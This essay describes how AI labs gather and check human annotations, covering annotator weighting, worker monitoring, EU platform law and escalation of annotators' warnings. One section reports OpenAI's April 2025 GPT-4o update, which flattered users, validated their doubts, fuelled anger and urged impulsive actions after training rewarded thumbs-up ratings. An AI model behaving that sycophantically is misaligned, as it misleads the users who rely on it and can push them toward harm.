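### Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights them differently, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Their example came from medicine, where several anaesthetists had assessed the same patients' fitness for an anaesthetic. The method estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together:

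1. Make a first guess at the true label of each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and count how often each annotator calls an unsafe answer safe or a safe answer unsafe. Count how common unsafe answers are overall.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is unsafe. Annotators who make fewer errors now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

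The method treats missing a dangerous answer and marking a safe one unsafe as separate errors because they mean different things. An annotator who marks everything unsafe never misses a dangerous answer, but their labels don't help distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones, so the method gives those labels no weight.

Here is step 3 for one answer. Suppose that 30% of answers are unsafe. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time on safe and unsafe answers alike, says "unsafe". Two others, who are right 60% of the time, say "safe". If the answer really is unsafe, the first annotator is right and the other two are wrong. If it is safe, the reverse holds. Multiplying the probabilities gives

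unsafe: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0432

safe: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0252

The probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0252), or about 63%, although the majority says it is safe. Two more annotators with 60% accuracy would have to say "safe" to bring the probability below half, to 43%. A lab shouldn't treat 63% as settled, and an answer like this is a good candidate for expert review.

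The multiplication is valid only if the annotators make their mistakes independently. If the two weaker annotators learned the task from the same misleading summary and always give the same answer, the second "safe" adds no information, and the right figure is 72%.

The method fails much more seriously when most annotators share a misunderstanding. Suppose nine of ten annotators learned from a vendor's note that good answers include a helpline, while the tenth has read the full policy. Whenever an answer gives an American number to a user abroad, the nine mark it as good and the tenth marks it as bad. The method first takes the majority's view as the truth, then records the tenth annotator as unreliable, and later rounds reinforce this. Buying more labels from the same pool reduces the estimate's uncertainty without making it more accurate.

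Gold tasks, which have answers set in advance, can expose a misunderstanding that annotators share, because the answers come from outside the annotator pool. But if the gold answers contain the same misunderstanding, they reinforce it. When nine out of ten annotators share the error, those nine score very well, and the lab has a reason to drop the tenth, who was right.

### Is disagreement an error?

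Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each item has one true label. This assumption is reasonable when annotators judge whether an answer contains a phone number, but much less so when they judge whether a joke is insulting. Researchers disagree about how to handle questions like the second.

Munir and colleagues argue that the field treats human disagreement as noise, a mistake their review calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy. The studies they review show that annotators' backgrounds affect their judgements. Annotators are significantly more likely to flag hate speech that targets their own racial group, and men's judgements of how safe a street looks miss risks that women experience. If a vendor applied a statistical method to a pool with few women, the method could classify the women as inaccurate.

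The review also gives reasons to distrust high agreement between annotators. Annotators in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the client wants, because an unexpected answer may cost them money. If kappa rises after a lab tightens its checks, annotators may understand the task better or may have learned to guess what the lab will accept, since either can improve their results on gold tasks and agreement scores.

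*The Consensus Trap* interprets published research from the standpoint of justice. It doesn't measure how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset comes from annotators' values and how much from haste. It covers conference papers, and labs publish little about how they handle disagreement in their own projects.

Labs have good reason to use a single standard in safety work. A lab has to decide whether its model will give self-harm methods to a distressed user, and it has to answer for that decision. If one annotator in ten thinks the model should give the methods, that is no reason for the model to do so a tenth of the time. A single standard also lets outsiders test whether the model meets it.

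Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2022), and advise teams to choose one openly. In *prescriptive* annotation, people apply someone else's view, so disagreement suggests a mistake or an ambiguous guideline. In *descriptive* annotation, people report their own views, and disagreement is part of the result. OpenAI's scoring rules for refusals were prescriptive. Anthropic's early crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" meant, which is close to descriptive annotation. The worst arrangement is to ask people for their own judgement and then penalise them for differing from the majority.

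I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a lab can enforce one rule and still record who disagreed with it. If the lab gives annotators some items again weeks later, it can see who contradicts themselves, which suggests haste or a hard question. If the dissenters give the same answers both times and most of them come from one country, they may know something the others don't. The lab can't learn either of these things if the vendor delivers only a majority label.

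Keeping each annotator's choice also affects training. In the hotline example, annotators favored the answer with the American number six to four, so the reward model scored it only slightly higher. If the vendor had reported only the majority choice from each set of ten, that answer would have won every time in the data, and the reward model would have learned a far larger lead from the same opinions.

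PrivacyAlign keeps the annotators' reasons, which a preference label alone would lose. Tamber and colleagues hold that human judgement partly defines what a privacy violation is. Every annotator had to write an explanation, and during training a language model was given the explanations for a prompt before it compared new responses to that prompt. The researchers report that this can work better than a trained reward model, which averages over people's preferences and has no access to the explanations when it scores a new response.

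### Chatbots, spam and borrowed accounts

All these statistics depend on the labels coming from the people the lab thinks it is paying. By 2023 this was already doubtful. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to spot machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

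Later studies found similar rates. In a follow-up study on another platform, Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half. However, summaries from workers who had been asked not to use a model contained fewer of the essential keywords. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of the Prolific participants surveyed admitted to using a language model for open-ended questions.

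These figures come from research platforms and from writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most effort. They don't measure how often a doctor on a vendor's project asks a chatbot to write a rubric, and workers may be less tempted to use one when they only have to click on the better of two answers. But models have improved a great deal since these studies, which gives workers more reason to use them.

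Gold tasks are a poor defence against annotators who use chatbots, because a chatbot that answers the gold tasks correctly gets the annotator through the check. The lab may still get accurate labels, but it paid for human judgement and received another model's, along with that model's systematic errors.

Some bad work is cruder. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about a project that Scale AI ran for Google. According to the documents, contributors flooded the project with spam in 2023 and 2024, including gibberish and chatbot text. Scale replied that it had safeguards to find and remove spam before the work reached customers. If so, the documents show how much spam the checks had to catch, but not how much reached Google.

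People can also work through accounts that someone else opened. A reporter for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* joined a WhatsApp group whose organiser, using a Kenyan phone number, offered "verified" accounts on Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance annotators. He said the accounts came from the United States, Canada and the Philippines. When the reporter posed as someone with a Spanish phone number, another man asked for help opening an Outlier account in Spain for him to use. Nothing indicates that Scale was connected to the group, and the advertisements don't show how many accounts were sold.

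The buyer of an account may be a good annotator who lives in a country where the platform offers less work. But the platform ties its quality records to the account, so if the seller passed the screening test and the buyer does the work, the estimated accuracy is the seller's. A lab that ordered judgements from people in Spain would also get judgements that reflect another country's assumptions but are labelled as Spanish.

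Tamber and colleagues tried to catch poor work by checking the annotators' explanations. A language model scored how specific each explanation was and flagged the weak ones. When it flagged a large share of someone's explanations, the researchers reviewed that person's work themselves and, if they confirmed the problem, removed all of that person's work. They also discarded work that people had clearly rushed. The finished dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people.

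Having a model read everything and a person make the decision is sensible, and it keeps annotators from losing their place over one odd answer. But chatbots are good at writing specific-sounding explanations, so this check favours someone who pastes from a chatbot over an honest annotator who writes tersely or in a second language. The researchers also reviewed annotations marked "unsure" and dropped them after confirming them. This makes the data cleaner, but "unsure" from a careful person may be the most useful response to an ambiguous case.

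The design also protects against the anchoring that worried Munir and colleagues. Annotators submitted their own labels and explanation before they saw a machine-written comparison, which listed what each response contained without judging it. They could then revise their answers.

### Screenshots, trackers and face checks

Vendors respond to chatbot use, spam and account sales partly by monitoring workers as well as checking what they submit. Outlier published terms for screen monitoring in August 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je*, the platform takes a screenshot about once a minute on selected projects and may sometimes record video. Outlier warns in the terms that the images can include private messages, notifications and information about other people. Monitoring runs only during work sessions on those projects, while the worker has screen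 sharing on.

A separate dispute concerns what the platform collects from its workers more generally. On 27 October 2026 noyb, a Vienna privacy group, filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale* lists two in Austria and one each in France, the Netherlands and Italy.

The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports allegations that up to 19 trackers record workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris that studied the platform, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a whole work session. The complaints also allege that workers must send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company, and that these checks are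 invasive and repeated without explanation. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none got an answer.

noyb also says that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook receive workers' personal data, including IP addresses and contact details. Centrum.cz sensibly points out that sending data to these companies doesn't prove that anyone used it for targeted advertising.

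Scale rejected the claims the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company says it discloses its practices and workers consent to them. It says it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It says the screen recorder is a separate tool that workers opt into and switch on themselves. It denies selling workers' personal data or using it to train customers' models.

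Much of the dispute is about consent. EU law requires people to give consent freely, and noyb says that Outlier forces workers through biometric verification to earn money. The trade in accounts shows that fraud prevention is a real need, but this need explains an identity check far better than a Facebook tracker, and regulators will have to assess each practice separately. Popular AI (2026) reports in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November. Rijo (2026) asks in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* whether the four countries' regulators will fine a company with no base in the EU.

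The complaints also ask regulators to look at how Outlier assigns tasks. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, said workers had told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even someone who worked all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes per task. Paying for speed like this creates some of the careless work that the platform's monitoring is meant to catch.

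### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets rules on automated management that protect freelancers as well as employees. It covers paid work done entirely online, although people mostly discuss it in connection with delivery riders and taxi drivers. It applies to work performed in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it could protect an annotator in Vienna who works for an American platform, but not one in Nairobi.

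Several of its rules bear directly on how a platform checks annotators:

- The platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, what it monitors, for what purpose and who receives the data. It must also explain the main factors in automated decisions and how much each one counts.
- It may not use automated systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while they are not working or offering to work.
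- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- Workers can get an explanation of an automated decision from a contact person with the authority to discuss it, and written reasons if the platform suspends them or refuses to pay.
- Workers can take their ratings and reviews with them to another platform.

Under these rules, a platform couldn't let software close someone's account because they failed too many gold tasks. A person would have to make the decision and give reasons. The platform would have to reveal that it scores people on hidden tasks and roughly how much the score matters, but it presumably wouldn't have to publish the answers, since doing so would make the tasks useless.

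It is less clear how the directive would treat the practices in the complaints. It forbids platforms from identifying a worker by comparing biometric data with a database of people's data. Matching a worker's face to their own passport is arguably different, so the ban may not cover it. Screenshots that capture private messages seem harder to reconcile with the rule on private conversations, even if the worker turned the recorder on.

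Directives take effect mainly through national law, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted three countries that had done so (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania also met the deadline, bringing the total to four of the 27, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive.

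The European Commission can now start proceedings against the rest. It would first send a warning letter and could eventually go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a separate directive on whistleblowers. Until national laws are in place, most annotators in the EU have to rely on the GDPR, as noyb has done.

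### Does monitoring improve the work?

Activity records can help detect bad work. In *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur recorded how crowdworkers clicked, scrolled and typed, and showed that these patterns could predict the quality of their submissions. Veselovsky and colleagues used keystrokes to find pasted text. A simple timer is enough to identify someone who picks the better of two long answers in four seconds and so almost certainly hasn't read them.

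Monitoring may help labs detect bad work, but the evidence that it gets people to do better work is weak. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers in many kinds of job. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored them more openly and less invasively. An average over many occupations could hide a benefit in annotation, where fraud is common and a platform can't meet its workers.

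There is less direct evidence about trust. More than 40% of platform workers report invasive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like management, according to a Eurofound report cited in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). This figure doesn't establish that surveillance made those workers trust their platforms less, since platforms that monitor heavily may also treat people badly in other ways.

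Mayer, Davis and Schoorman point out that strong controls also have a drawback for the employer. Good behaviour then looks like a response to the controls, so the employer learns little about who would behave well without them.

A lab or vendor could test much of this cheaply. It could randomly assign annotators to light or heavy monitoring, have experts grade a sample of the labels without knowing which group produced them, and count the questions and corrections each group sends in. No lab or vendor appears to have published such a trial, although they routinely run similar comparisons on their models.

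## How questions, doubtful cases and warnings travel back to the lab

Annotators are often the first to notice that a rule doesn't work, because they apply it to hundreds of cases its author never considered. The lab benefits only if their doubts reach someone who can change the rule. *Escalation* means passing a question, a doubtful case or a warning to a person with the authority to decide.

Annotators have a lot to tell the lab. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), professional annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of lapses in concentration (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most wanted their clients to spend more time and money on instructions.

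### The path from a doubt to a revised guideline

Take the suicide hotline again. An annotator in Nairobi notices that answers with an American number keep winning, and she thinks the guidelines should say something about where the user lives. On a project that a vendor runs, her doubt might travel like this:

1. *The annotator* decides whether to speak up. If she earns money per task, she writes her report unpaid, and a speed target makes the delay count against her. She may also fear that a question will look like a mistake and lower her score. Language can stop her too. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of Latin American data workers, found that they received instructions, contracts and non-disclosure agreements in English, which they understood only partly or not at all.
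2. *The team lead* may settle the matter on the spot. That is often sensible, but if the lead guesses, the team starts following a rule that nobody at the lab has seen. A lead with an output target may simply tell her to get on with it.
3. *The vendor's project manager* chooses what to raise with the client. Pointing out a hole in the client's guidelines can sound like an excuse for late work, and some vendors get nearly half their revenue from one client.
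4. *The lab's contact* may be responsible for delivery dates and know little about the self-harm policy. To this person the report can look like a labelling detail.
5. *The policy owner*, who is responsible for the rule, may reject the change because the rule is deliberate. Changing it could also mean relabelling thousands of comparisons.
6. *The revised guideline* goes back down through the same people. If the annotator never hears what became of her report, she has little reason to send another.

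On some projects, questions reach the lab much more simply. The contractors on OpenAI's InstructGPT and the annotators on Meta's SAM 2 could ask the researchers directly in a chat room.

On the longer path, most reports can be lost even if everyone passes on most of what they see. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team lead, the project manager and the lab's contact each pass on 70% of the reports they receive. The policy owner then gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34% of them. If only half of the annotators who notice a problem report it, the figure falls to 17%. Removing one layer raises the 34% to 49%, and getting all three to pass on 90% instead raises it to 73%.

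A serious fault may not reach the lab even when many annotators report it, because the same team lead probably handles all the reports and decides once whether to pass the issue on. If each layer makes a single decision about the issue, its chance of reaching the lab stays at 34% however many annotators report it. By comparison, if five reports each had an independent 34% chance, at least one would arrive about 88% of the time. A lab could estimate its own figure by asking a few annotators to report a fault that it had planted in the guidelines, then counting the reports that arrive.

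Reports also change on the way to the lab. A warning that "people in Kenya will get a useless number" may arrive as "annotators request clarification on hotlines", which sounds much less urgent.

Managers can also get more questions than they can handle. The vendor micro1 writes in *Project Instructions* that this happened on its biggest project, where 800 developers worked every day. It put an AI bot in the project's Slack channel that replies only when its confidence is high, and says this saved $20,000 a month. However, micro1 advises against letting a bot answer questions about the project's instructions, since an invented answer could be costly. If a bot did answer them, the lab also wouldn't learn which instructions people keep asking about unless someone read the bot's logs.

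*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of power in data annotation companies, points out that practical knowledge of the work often stays with individual workers, so a company can lose it when they leave. If nobody has written down the answers to earlier questions, the next team has to work them out again.

### Google's rule on skipping prompts

An annotator can give the lab useful information just by skipping a task that needs a doctor or a programmer. The lab can then pass the task to someone better qualified, and if annotators skip many medical prompts, the lab can see that the project needs more doctors.

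In December 2024 Google reportedly restricted when contractors hired through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could skip prompts while rating answers from its Gemini models. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on TechCrunch's reading of internal guidance, raters had previously been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new rule was: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

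One contractor objected that they had thought the point of skipping was to improve accuracy by giving the prompt to someone better. Google replied that raters give valuable feedback on style and format as well as content. It said that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood.

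Google's defence is partly reasonable. Someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart drugs is readable, and a note that says "I don't know this field" is more informative than a silent skip. But the note only helps if it stays attached to the rating and someone acts on it. If a later step keeps only the scores, a clear, well-formatted answer with the wrong dose may look like a good answer. Google's point about algorithms doesn't remove this risk, because a lab that uses ratings to measure its systems can still misjudge them.

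The new rule also removes a safeguard that the note doesn't replace. A rater's doubt used to keep a prompt out of the results until someone qualified had looked at it, but now the rater rates the prompt anyway and adds the doubt as a comment on the rating.

### The GPT-4o testers who felt something was off

People in charge can receive a warning and still give it too little weight. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

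OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to launch a model update that combined several changes. These changes, which had each looked beneficial, included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares the results with those from the old one. In-house experts had also talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off.

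Some of the experts were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged the fault, sycophancy, in this round of testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk before and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. It therefore had to choose between good figures and an impression that its testers couldn't quite explain. It chose the figures, mainly because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

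The A/B test figures were not fully independent of the problem, because the test counted thumbs-up ratings and part of the training had rewarded answers that got them. A model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on such a test. The testers used a different standard because they were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

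OpenAI's original decision had some justification. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that a release involves something like hundreds of signals, and notes that odd models are common and hard to diagnose. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. The chance that an update is bad when testers feel uneasy about it is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. That may not justify cancelling a launch, but it easily justifies spending a few days asking the testers for examples and building a test around them.

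OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including personality, reliability and deception, as possible reasons to block a launch. Its blocking tests had previously focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It committed to stop a launch based on qualitative impressions even when A/B tests look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It also planned tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial phase for users who want to give feedback.

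These testers worked inside OpenAI, understood the policy and had no vendor between them and the people making the decision. By the earlier calculation, their reports had close to a 100% chance of arriving. A contractor who felt a model was slightly off would have been in a weaker position, and OpenAI's promised changes don't include a way for a vendor's annotators to influence a launch.

### What a more direct connection changes

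One obvious remedy is to let annotators talk to the researchers. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM from May 2024 to May 2025. Both groups wrote conversations to test chatbots that look up documents before they answer. The work is demanding because annotators have to think of a series of hard questions, check which passages are relevant and correct the chatbot's replies to match the passages.

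IBM employed one group itself, paid them by the hour and let them communicate directly with the researchers. The other group worked for an outside annotation service and had a per-task incentive. A representative of the service relayed all their instructions and all feedback in both directions.

The internal group produced better conversations, spent longer on the task and viewed the software more positively, but their conversations were fewer and less varied. Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the feedback loop, but the groups also had different employers and pay, so the comparison can't isolate the loop's effect. Someone paid by the hour can spend longer on a difficult question without losing pay. A cleaner test would randomly assign annotators from one vendor to direct or indirect contact and pay them all the same way.

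Annotators who talk to researchers every week may come to share the researchers' assumptions. That loss of variety would matter for safety work, because a lab needs people who notice what its own staff would miss.

### Partnership on AI's guidelines and templates

Other remedies leave the chain in place and set out each party's duties to the others. The best-known set comes from Partnership on AI (2022), a nonprofit of AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its five guidelines for "data enrichment", meaning labelling and the other human work that prepares data for AI, cover pay, pilot projects, choosing suitable workers, instructions and communication.

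In its communication guideline, Partnership on AI expects a lab to decide before the project starts how often it will be in touch with workers or their managers. Workers must know whom to contact, and how, if they have a question or concern or want to contest rejected work. The lab must also collect their feedback on all aspects of the project and adjust the project accordingly. In a separate guideline, Partnership on AI recommends a paid pilot in which representative workers test whether the instructions are clear. In the hotline case, a pilot with a few annotators outside the United States might have exposed the problem before the main work began.

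The nonprofit's *Good Instructions Checklist for Data Enrichment Projects* (2022) lists a contact route among the things instructions should include, along with the criteria for accepting work and an explanation of how the lab will use the data. For projects that may reject work, it adds examples of edge cases and common mistakes, and a practice mode that shows workers the answer after each task. Others had already proposed a scheme for grading annotation projects, *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation* (2021), which rates instructions "poor" if they give annotators no way to ask questions.

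In 2024 Partnership on AI published two further documents as drafts for public comment. The *Data Enrichment Vendor Engagement Guidance* (2024) lists questions for labs to discuss with vendors before and during a project, including who will answer workers' questions and whether the vendor or a third party will run the grievance process. During the project, lab and vendor are supposed to review workers' feedback and the number of questions they ask every week, to see whether the instructions need work. Vendors already have this information, and it is worth using. A sudden rise in questions about one rule can reveal a problem even if the project manager is reluctant to call the rule faulty. A fall in questions is harder to interpret, because workers may have understood the rule or given up asking.

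Under the *Transparency Template*, each development team would report how often it communicates with workers, how they can reach it and how it collects their feedback at the end. The company as a whole would report whether it tracks response times to workers' questions, and what it does with the results. This information would let outsiders tell whether the communication channel works.

These documents are mainly about fair treatment. They would not stop an annotator from reporting that a model seems dangerous, but the template has no place to record how many such warnings a lab received or who decided how to respond. A lab could easily add counts of how many reports reached the policy owner and how many changed a rule.

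Public reporting mostly doesn't cover how workers' questions and warnings reach the lab. In August 2025 Partnership on AI wrote that AI's effects on workers were still largely absent from the industry's transparency and documentation efforts. Labs tend to disclose details in technical papers or after something goes wrong. Meta's 2025 SAM 3 paper describes a weekly vendor meeting and a spreadsheet of answers, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update explains how in-house testers' impressions affected one decision.

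Some vendors have changed their procedures under outside pressure. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms on working conditions, gave Appen 4 out of 10 and credited it with initiatives to promote a collective voice for workers. Appen made 15 changes after talking to Fairwork, including a more transparent appeals process. But appeals concern decisions about workers, so a vendor can have a good appeals process without passing workers' doubts about the guidelines on to its client.

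### DeepMind's experience with the guidelines

DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI to put the guidelines into practice, and the two organisations published the results in 2022. The lab already had an ethics committee for behavioural research, but its rules were a poor fit for annotation because they assume that participants can leave freely and that their pay doesn't depend on completing a task successfully. Partnership on AI reports that DeepMind wanted central guidance so that each research team wouldn't have to work out its own practices.

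Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* reports that DeepMind teams received a two-page summary of the guidelines, the instructions checklist, a comparison of vendors and a list of living wages. A Human Data Review Group, with members from DeepMind's responsibility, ethics, legal, security and data teams, now had to assess each project. A team with a strong justification could ask for an exception, but the group would grant none to paying a living wage or to giving workers a clear way to contact researchers with questions, concerns or technical problems. On paper, the contact requirement meant that a vendor's project manager could no longer decide which questions reached the researchers.

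Two research teams tested the process. The people running the trial interviewed and surveyed them before labelling began and again during or after it. Partnership on AI's *Reactions, Impact, and Next Steps* reports that the researchers were generally positive. They found the review efficient and said it made them think about how a project's design would affect workers. Some had worried about the extra time and cost, but DeepMind's leadership expected better data and less repeated work to save time and money. Researchers also wanted examples from earlier projects and office hours for questions, much the same help that annotators want.

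Regular contact with workers was harder than expected. Some platforms limited how much researchers could message workers, and privacy restrictions made it difficult to hire the same people again. Partnership on AI suggested that DeepMind consider managed services, in which a vendor organises the workforce, for projects that need more communication. That could make contact more regular, but it would also put a project manager between researchers and workers again.

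The case study describes how DeepMind adopted the guidelines. It does not measure safety or show that more warnings reached researchers or that the labels improved. The trial collected opinions from researchers but not from annotators. Partnership on AI acknowledges that it was hard to assess the ultimate effect on workers so soon, and says that it is not in a position to audit AI companies. Paterson and Hawkins (2022) nevertheless wrote in DeepMind's own announcement, *Best practices for data enrichment*, that the new process had improved the workers' experience. The case study does not establish this, though it may be true.

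The guidelines also call for matching tasks to workers' expertise, which fits poorly with telling raters not to skip specialist prompts. DeepMind is part of Google, but its guidelines may not have covered the raters GlobalLogic supplied two years later.

### Letting data workers help write the documentation

In Partnership on AI's approach, the lab mostly writes the documents and the workers comment on them. Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead asked data workers to help design the documents. For *Documenting Data Production Processes*, they spent two and a half years with two outsourcing companies, Alamo in Buenos Aires and Action Data in Sofia, where they conducted 33 interviews, ran five design workshops and developed prototypes. They listened to workers, managers and clients, but came to focus especially on the workers because they usually had no say in how the work was organised.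 At the workshops, they provided interpreters and tried to keep managers from dominating the discussion.

The participants wanted documentation that would inform workers about the task, the teams involved and the pay, and would also carry workers' feedback to the client. Miceli and colleagues suggest designing it as a *boundary object*, something that different groups can use for their own purposes while its core stays the same. For example, a botanist and a tourist can use the same city map to find different things. On an annotation project, annotators might use a shared record to look up the current rule on hotlines, while the policy owner uses it to see every doubt that annotators had raised about that rule.

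Such a record would serve a different purpose from much existing paperwork. *The Data-Production Dispositif* found that Alamo's project documentation worked as "insurance" that could help settle disagreements with dissatisfied clients. A vendor that keeps records for this reason may hesitate to include its workers' complaints about the instructions.

Miceli and colleagues produced requirements and prototypes for documentation but did not test whether it led to better labels. Such studies are still few. Jungs de Almeida, D'Ignazio and Suresh (2026) note that many people have proposed better principles for data work but little research shows how to apply them. In their own case study, journalists and activists annotated news reports about gender-related violence in several languages, with workshops and repeated revisions. A lab has an obvious reason to listen to people with that knowledge,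 so a study of the same method on a large commercial project, where annotators are paid per task and the client has a deadline, would be more informative.

Participation can also be narrow. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines a set of participatory activities for documenting datasets and acknowledges that they can encourage useful criticism. But the organisers had fixed the goals in advance, so participants had little room to question the larger aims of the AI system. An annotator in this position might get a rule about foreign hotlines added but have no way to ask whether the chatbot should be counselling people in crisis at all.

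DiSalvo and Rothschild describe a workplace where data workers did raise a question of that size. The workers questioned and resisted a project they had concluded was harmful, and the researchers argue that workers should be able to refuse such work. A refusal is less likely than a question to get lost on its way to the lab, because the work stops until someone responds. But this depends on the workers acting together. If a single freelancer refuses a task, the platform can offer it to someone else, and the lab may never learn of the objection unless the freelancer goes to the press or a regulator.

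## What workers are told about the client, the purpose and the risks

Workers can only refuse a harmful project if they have some idea what it is for. Annotators often don't know which lab will receive their work, which model it is for, what the lab will do with the labels or how the vendor calculates annotators' scores. One worker quoted in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* had labelled satellite images and wondered what they were for. Contractors on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, also said they were unsure what they were helping to build, according to Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*. Nieman Lab lists OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Outlier's customers, so a contractor can guess who the client is without knowing which company a task is for.

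Researchers also have difficulty tracing who supplies whom. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* relied partly on records that workers obtained by using their legal right to see their own data.

### How vendors keep projects confidential

Annotators commonly sign a non-disclosure agreement before they see any tasks. It typically forbids them to share or reuse the client's name, the guidelines, the tasks or the software, even after the work ends, though the law limits what such agreements can forbid. The communications expert who told Bianet about the "No DMs!" profiles asked the site not to print her real name because of her contract's confidentiality clauses. A worker for the staffing firm Digitive told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that these agreements hurt people's résumés because workers can't describe their work in any detail.

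Vendors also use project code names. The worker sees something like "Project Heron" in a task list and never sees the name of the lab.

Splitting the work into small tasks hides the purpose too, even if the vendor does it mainly for speed. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, quoted in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, describes a worker who listened to snippets of conversation with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, and checked the transcripts. That person could do the job well and learn almost nothing about the product. Casilli also describes an American company that subcontracts recruitment to a Chinese platform, which subcontracts to a Japanese one. With so many companies involved, the company that deals with the worker may not know the purpose either.

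### Reasons for secrecy and how far they go

Labs seldom explain these choices publicly, but some of the choices have good reasons. A competitor can infer from a batch of tasks about tax law what the next model is supposed to be good at, and many vendors serve competing labs. Security is another reason, because someone who knows exactly what a safety filter detects can explain how to get around it.

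Hiding information can also make judgements fairer. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, compares results from two versions of the search algorithm side by side. If he knew which version was new, he might favour it without meaning to. Medical researchers hide which patients received the real drug for a similar reason.

Test questions also need to be kept confidential, because labs measure a model with questions it hasn't seen in training. If an annotator posts a question and its answer on a forum, and a later model trains on text from that forum, a correct answer may show only that the model has memorised it.

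Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms say they reveal little about suspensions to avoid helping scammers. She objected that honest people then lose their income without learning why.

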